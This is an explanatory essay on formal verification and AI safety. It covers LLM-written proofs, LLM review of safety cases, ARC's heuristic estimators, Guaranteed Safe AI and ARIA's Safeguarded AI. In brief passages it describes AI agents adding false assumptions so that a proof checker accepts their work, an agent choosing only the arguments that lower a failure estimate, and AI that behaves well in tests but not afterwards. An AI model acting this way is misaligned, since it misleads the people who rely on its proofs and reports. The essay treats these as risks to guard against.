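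The experiment was easier than an engineer's task in one respect, because each problem came with an answer to check against. An engineer designing a new pump has no such answer, but can build it and compare its behaviour with the model's predictions. Mathematicians have no comparable test for a translated definition.

Once a model exists, AI can do much of the proving. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues tested GPT-5 on five systems that KeYmaera X could not verify automatically, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling of a nuclear plant, which had taken a human expert three days to verify. GPT-5 wrote a proof, KeYmaera X reported where it failed, and GPT-5 tried again. It proved two of the five when given the full history of its attempts each time, and all five when it instead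 wrote itself a summary after each attempt. With summaries, each proof took no more than eight runs and $24 of model use.

Another of the five concerns a forest department that has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers for ever. It can release animals but not remove them, and it never knows how long it will have to wait for its next chance. With positive constants a, b, d and g, the populations change like this:

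```text
prey'      = a · prey − b · prey · predators
predators' = d · prey · predators − g · predators
```

An ecologist might reason that the populations have a natural balance, so the department should release enough animals to reach it, and then nothing will change. The right-hand sides of both equations are zero when there are g/d prey and a/b predators. For the argument to work, the balance has to be above the minimum numbers, and neither population may start above the balance. GPT-5 found a 49-line proof that covers every value of the constants meeting these conditions and any waiting time. This is close to what engineers would want from AI, a complete proof built on a one-sentence physical insight. But people had already written the equations, the assumptions and the goal.

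KeYmaera X proves properties of a model of the controller, so someone still has to show that the real code behaves like the model. In principle, users could write both proofs in Lean or Rocq and have the checker confirm that they fit together. Neither system has hybrid programs built in, so users have to define them first or divide time into steps, as `hourly_limit` does. Researchers have embedded KeYmaera X's logic in another proof assistant, PVS. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a neural network controls the physical system.

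### Language models as authors and reviewers

In the experiments with KeYmaera X, a program could check whether a proof was complete. There is no comparable check for a safety case written in English, so it is hard to judge how well AI writes or reviews one.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review safety cases in GSN from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They expressed established review criteria as logical rules and built the prompts from these rules. They then scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real weaknesses, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to use, so Yu and colleagues would keep human reviewers. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

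*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a review for NASA, covers 14 works on language models and safety cases. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters and four to formalise parts of an argument, with some overlap. Only eight tested how well the models did. Some tests merely quizzed a model on the notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others compared a model's output with something people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters of 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had listed.

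Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown the models to be effective. The examples were small, came from academic papers and may have been in the training data. A model scored against a human list also gets no credit for a good objection that the people missed. RAIN's success on the Parcas theorems is hard to reconcile with their broader view that language models only reproduce patterns from their training data, because the theorems first appeared online after the release of the model RAIN used. But Rocq checked those proofs, and no equivalent check would show that a model's list of hazards is complete.

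More recent research aims to make the output easier to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about grading suggested defeaters automatically, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) is about linking the help a model gives with medical-device safety to evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system could not do serious harm through cyberattacks. Language models act as a panel of experts and estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims. Confidence was difficult to quantify, but the attempt helped to improve the safety case.

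For now, using AI to suggest defeaters seems safer than using it to write whole arguments. If a model suggests that the bag might drain by gravity, an engineer can check in minutes, so a bad suggestion wastes little time. But a whole argument that overlooks gravity can be as convincing to read as one that accounts for it.

Engineers also discover what they have overlooked by writing the argument. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) raises the possibility that people produce good safety cases because they struggle with them. The pump's designer would learn about the restarts by failing to finish the proof. An agent stuck at the same point could add `few` as an assumption, as agents on other projects have done, and Lean would accept the file. The designer would then learn of the problem only by reading the theorem's assumptions, so the agent should list in plain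 English each assumption it added and ask the designer whether it is true of the pump.

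## When understanding yields an estimate and not a proof

Some engineering knowledge has the form "nothing makes this fail, so it won't". Suppose every infusion pump in a hospital labels its dose reports with a 64-bit hash, a number that a fixed function computes from the report's text. The nurses' station uses the hashes to recognise reports it already has. If two different reports had the same hash (a collision), the station would discard the second.

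The designer isn't worried. A million reports form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a 64-bit hash has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so the expected number of collisions is:

```text
(5 × 10¹¹ pairs) / (1.8 × 10¹⁹ values)  ≈  2.7 × 10⁻⁸
```

That is about three in 100 million, and engineers routinely rely on calculations like this. But the calculation treats the hashes as independent random numbers, and nobody has proved that the outputs of this fixed function behave that way. The same report always gets the same hash, so no chance is involved. A computer could compare all the hashes for a particular million reports in about a second, but the designer's claim is about reports that no pump has sent yet.

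### What a proof has to assume

An agent that needed "no collisions" to finish a proof about the station might add it as an assumption. Lean can show that this assumption is always false:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem impossible (hash : ℕ → Fin (2 ^ 64))
    (no_collisions : Function.Injective hash) : False :=
  not_injective_infinite_finite hash no_collisions
```

`Fin (2 ^ 64)` contains the numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and `Function.Injective` means that different inputs have different outputs. The input is a natural number because we can number all possible texts. There are infinitely many texts but only finitely many hashes, so some texts must share a hash. A theorem that assumes no two texts share a hash therefore doesn't apply to any hash function.

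Formal work therefore assumes something weaker, usually randomness or hardness. The randomness assumption is that the pump picks its hash function at random from a large family, without looking at the reports. For suitable families, mathematicians have proved that any two different reports collide with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁶⁴. Adding up this probability over all pairs of reports proves that the designer's figure is an upper limit, but only for a pump that chooses its function this way. Cryptographers also often reason about a fixed function as if it were random.

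Cryptographers can make a hardness assumption, that no feasible program can find a collision (two texts with the same hash), and prove that anyone who broke their protocol could also find one. The assumption is plausible for good 256-bit hashes but false for a 64-bit hash, because an attacker who tries about 5 billion texts has an even chance of finding a collision. Google DeepMind's proof about the Signal protocol likewise assumes that the basic cryptographic operations work as described. In each case, the designer's actual reason, that nothing connects one report's hash to another's, becomes an assumption, and Lean does not check whether it is sensible.

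### Making the guess precise

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a computer could evaluate reasons of this kind. The presumption of independence is a default rule for estimating the probability that two events both happen. If we know nothing about how they are related, we multiply their estimated probabilities, and we revise the answer if we later notice a connection.

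Mathematicians use this rule to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so the rule gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. But if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, which makes that second number twice as likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The estimate implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. The same first step also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but noticing that one number in each such pair is even is enough to overturn that prediction.

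Christiano and colleagues judged from a sample that they could find convincing arguments of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. Their question is how to tell the good arguments from the bad ones by a fixed procedure. A heuristic estimator would take a formally defined quantity and any number of arguments and, unlike a proof checker, would always return a best guess. For the dose reports it might work like this:

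```text
estimate(collisions)          ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸
estimate(collisions, A)       ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁸
estimate(collisions, A, B)    ≈ 190

A: the function only produces even numbers
B: the function ignores the time of day, and 20 of the
   reports differ only in the time of day
```

Argument A halves the number of possible values, which doubles the estimate. Argument B identifies 20 reports that must all have the same hash, and they form 190 pairs.

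The paper proposes six properties that a good estimator should have, shown here with examples about the hashes.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of the number 7 is 7. |
| Linearity | The estimate for two wards' collisions together is the sum of the two wards' estimates. |
| Respect for proofs | After a proof that at least one collision exists, the estimate is never below 1. |
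| Irrelevant arguments | A fact about the pump's battery changes nothing. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating arguments A and B, or giving B first, changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | Without a reason to think two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates. |

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that has all six properties, though each sounds easy to satisfy. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more than that. Exactly one of the four combinations is true, so their estimates should add up to 1. But the midpoint for each is 1/2, so they add up to 2, which violates linearity.

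They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every valid argument should improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. Proving that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has made the estimate worse. This happens by chance even when people choose arguments honestly, and someone who chooses them to mislead can usually succeed.

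That would be a serious weakness if AI agents supplied the arguments. Lean rejects an agent's wrong proofs, but an agent using a heuristic estimator could search for valid arguments that lower a pump's estimated failure rate and leave out those that raise it. Users would probably need a second agent to look for the omitted arguments, and could not be sure it had found them all.

A sequel, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that more arguments would probably raise an estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

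### Explanations that shorten proofs

Neural networks are an extreme case of systems that work without anyone being able to say why, but researchers have explained how a few tiny ones work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) turned such explanations into proofs. The networks were small transformers (the type of network used in language models) trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Each theorem guaranteed a minimum accuracy for a network.

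The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. For four numbers between 0 and 63, it takes about 16.8 million runs, but for ten numbers it would take more than a billion billion.

An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof could then check the two steps separately. For the attention step, it could compare the numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, and then calculate how much the remaining numbers could disturb the result. But the proof must assume the worst about everything it has not computed, so the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the network's true accuracy.

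Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of a network, and measured how this affected the proofs' length and the accuracy they guaranteed. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They also found that the guaranteed accuracy can be used to grade an explanation of the network, because an unfaithful explanation leaves more unexplained and so gives a weaker guarantee. A wrong explanation therefore gets a low score, even if it sounds convincing.

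The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a real network is only approximately true, and it leaves small errors with no pattern. Suppose there are 100 of them, each either +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 in size, in case they all have the same sign. If they are independent, the total is usually around 10 in size. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the worst case with a typical case, using heuristic arguments like those of Christiano and colleagues.

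Their networks had a single layer and lacked components that practical ones have. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing really new about the networks from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to score explanations, whoever came up with them, and cites two later papers that use it. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns the highest accuracy it can guarantee. The explanation scores well if the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation to obtain.

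### Predicting a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, now works mainly on such typical-case estimates for neural networks. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains its central conjecture in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The conjecture is that if we can estimate something by running a system on random inputs, we should be able to estimate it at least as well by analysing how the system works.

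Sampling and ARC's kind of estimator treat unseen cases differently. An overview on ARC's website illustrates this with the question of whether whole numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. If 60 of 100 sampled numbers score +1, sampling gives an average score of 0.2, on the assumption that the other billion numbers resemble these 100. ARC's kind of estimator gives about 0.00000002, on the assumption that the others balance out unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC hopes that not extrapolating from the sample will help with an AI system that behaves well in every test but not afterwards.

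ARC has proved that the approach works for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers simple layered networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average output of each neuron, how the outputs vary together and, for more precision, how far they depart from a bell curve. It leaves out the more complicated relationships, much as the designer ignores possible relationships between hashes.

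To reach an error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² steps. Wu and colleagues' best method takes fewer steps by a factor of n, provided that ε is small enough:

```text
sampling:     n² / ε²
their method: n / ε²
```

In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, because sampling gives little information about a one-in-a-billion event without billions of runs, whereas a calculation doesn't require the event to occur.

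But a trained network has structure that a random one lacks, for example when it has learned to find the largest number, and an estimator has to take that structure into account. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the networks themselves, and he puts the chance of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, the researchers may well know within 6 to 12 months.

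### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers want guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design in which a world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks the system against both. The guarantee can be a proof that the specification always holds in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

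Suppose that an AI system sets the infusion pump's rate, and that more than 50 mg of the drug in the patient's body is dangerous. A very simple version of the guarantee looks like this:

```lean
theorem stays_safe (amount rate cleared : Nat)
    (now : amount ≤ 50)                -- the patient is safe at present
    (patient : amount ≤ 10 * cleared)  -- the body clears at least a tenth an hour
    (gate : rate ≤ 5) :                -- the verifier allows at most 5 mg an hour
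    amount + rate - cleared ≤ 50 := by omega
```

The conclusion is the specification for the end of the hour, the assumption `patient` is the world model, and `gate` is the verifier's check on each rate the AI proposes. By induction, the patient is safe at the end of every hour, however the AI chooses its rates.

The proof leaves out the AI's inner workings, so it avoids one objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model has billions of weights, far too many for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. Fetzer made the same argument about processors, but there is far better evidence about how a processor adds than about how a sick patient clears a drug.

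Nora Ammann, who worked on the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. The theorem above, for example, covers every patient who clears at least a tenth of the drug each hour, so nobody has to know the exact figure. If a patient's kidneys failed and the body cleared only 5% an hour, 50 mg could become 52.5 mg, and the theorem would not apply. The designer could widen the model to include patients who clear none of the drug, but then the only dosing rate that is safe indefinitely is zero. A useful model has to be narrow enough to permit treatment, and only measurements on patients can show how narrow it can be without excluding real cases.

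### Objections that cheaper proof answers

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). It argues that proofs that drones cannot cause harm would be so valuable that engineers would already have them if they were remotely practical. This argument is now much weaker for software. Software proofs were rare largely because they took so much expert labour, and AI now does much of that labour.

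Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected no comparable help with models of the world until AI became superhuman, by which time it would be too late. The experiments with KeYmaera X also provide some evidence against this. Language models are useful for writing down known science precisely, but they cannot work out how fast a new drug leaves the body without experimental data.

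Making proofs easier to find also reduces the data a model needs. Dickson points out that a precise simulation needs detailed measurements of its starting conditions, and that Google's scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain. A proof that covers a whole range of starting conditions doesn't need such detail. It is usually harder to find than a calculation for one case, but AI provers have greatly reduced this kind of difficulty.

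### Objections that it leaves standing

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal tools to check the landing software, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. So even if proofs took no effort and made the software perfect, about 80% of the risk would remain.

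The sharpest disagreement is over Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA-making machines should come with a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

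Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation would be enough to show that a virus cannot infect people. It would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test is a good example of overapproximation, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", so a virus that destroys wheat would pass. It also relies on a model of protein interactions that never misses a pair that would let the virus in, and only laboratory work could support that assumption.

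A reader called the criticism uncharitable because the proposals included narrower goals, such as a machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. Someone with a list of the forbidden sequences and the machine's software could prove that today, but the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list.

The same difficulty arises even when the whole system is software. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. Another commenter accepts this for proofs that a program does what its owner wants, but not for proofs that it does no harm elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program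 might ever contact, and since nobody can write that specification, no amount of proving would help.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann does not expect guaranteed safe AI to produce safe chatbots. The approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

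Runtime monitoring, as with the pump's flow sensor, can also guard against a wrong world model. If blood tests show more of the drug than the world model allows, a simple backup controller can take over from the AI. The proof then only has to show that the AI never puts the system in a state the backup can't recover from, which may require checking only a few steps ahead. This is probably the best reply to Dickson, and it gets easier to apply as proofs take less work. But the monitor has to measure the right thing in time, and the backup needs a safe action to take. Stopping the pump, for example, is dangerous with some drugs.

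Dickson also asks how a user could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks, on tamper-resistant hardware, that tie a proof to a particular system. Those checks could confirm which software the pump runs, but somebody would still have to inspect the motor and the tubing.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to have AI control real systems, such as power grids, through a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

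ARIA has since dropped large parts of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, and moved £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA later cancelled its second round of projects on physical systems too, but let the first round finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the code on millions of Android devices, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

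ARIA has moved the programme's main demonstrations from physical systems to software, where Dickson expected formal proof to work. Grids, medical devices and other physical systems remain a later goal. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to Dickson's objections. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also says international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

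According to the revised plan, trust in a result will depend mostly on its specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Part of the programme develops ways for people to write and examine these specifications and assumptions. As an example of the work involved, one of the programme's first-round teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains so that it could model how medicines reach patients.
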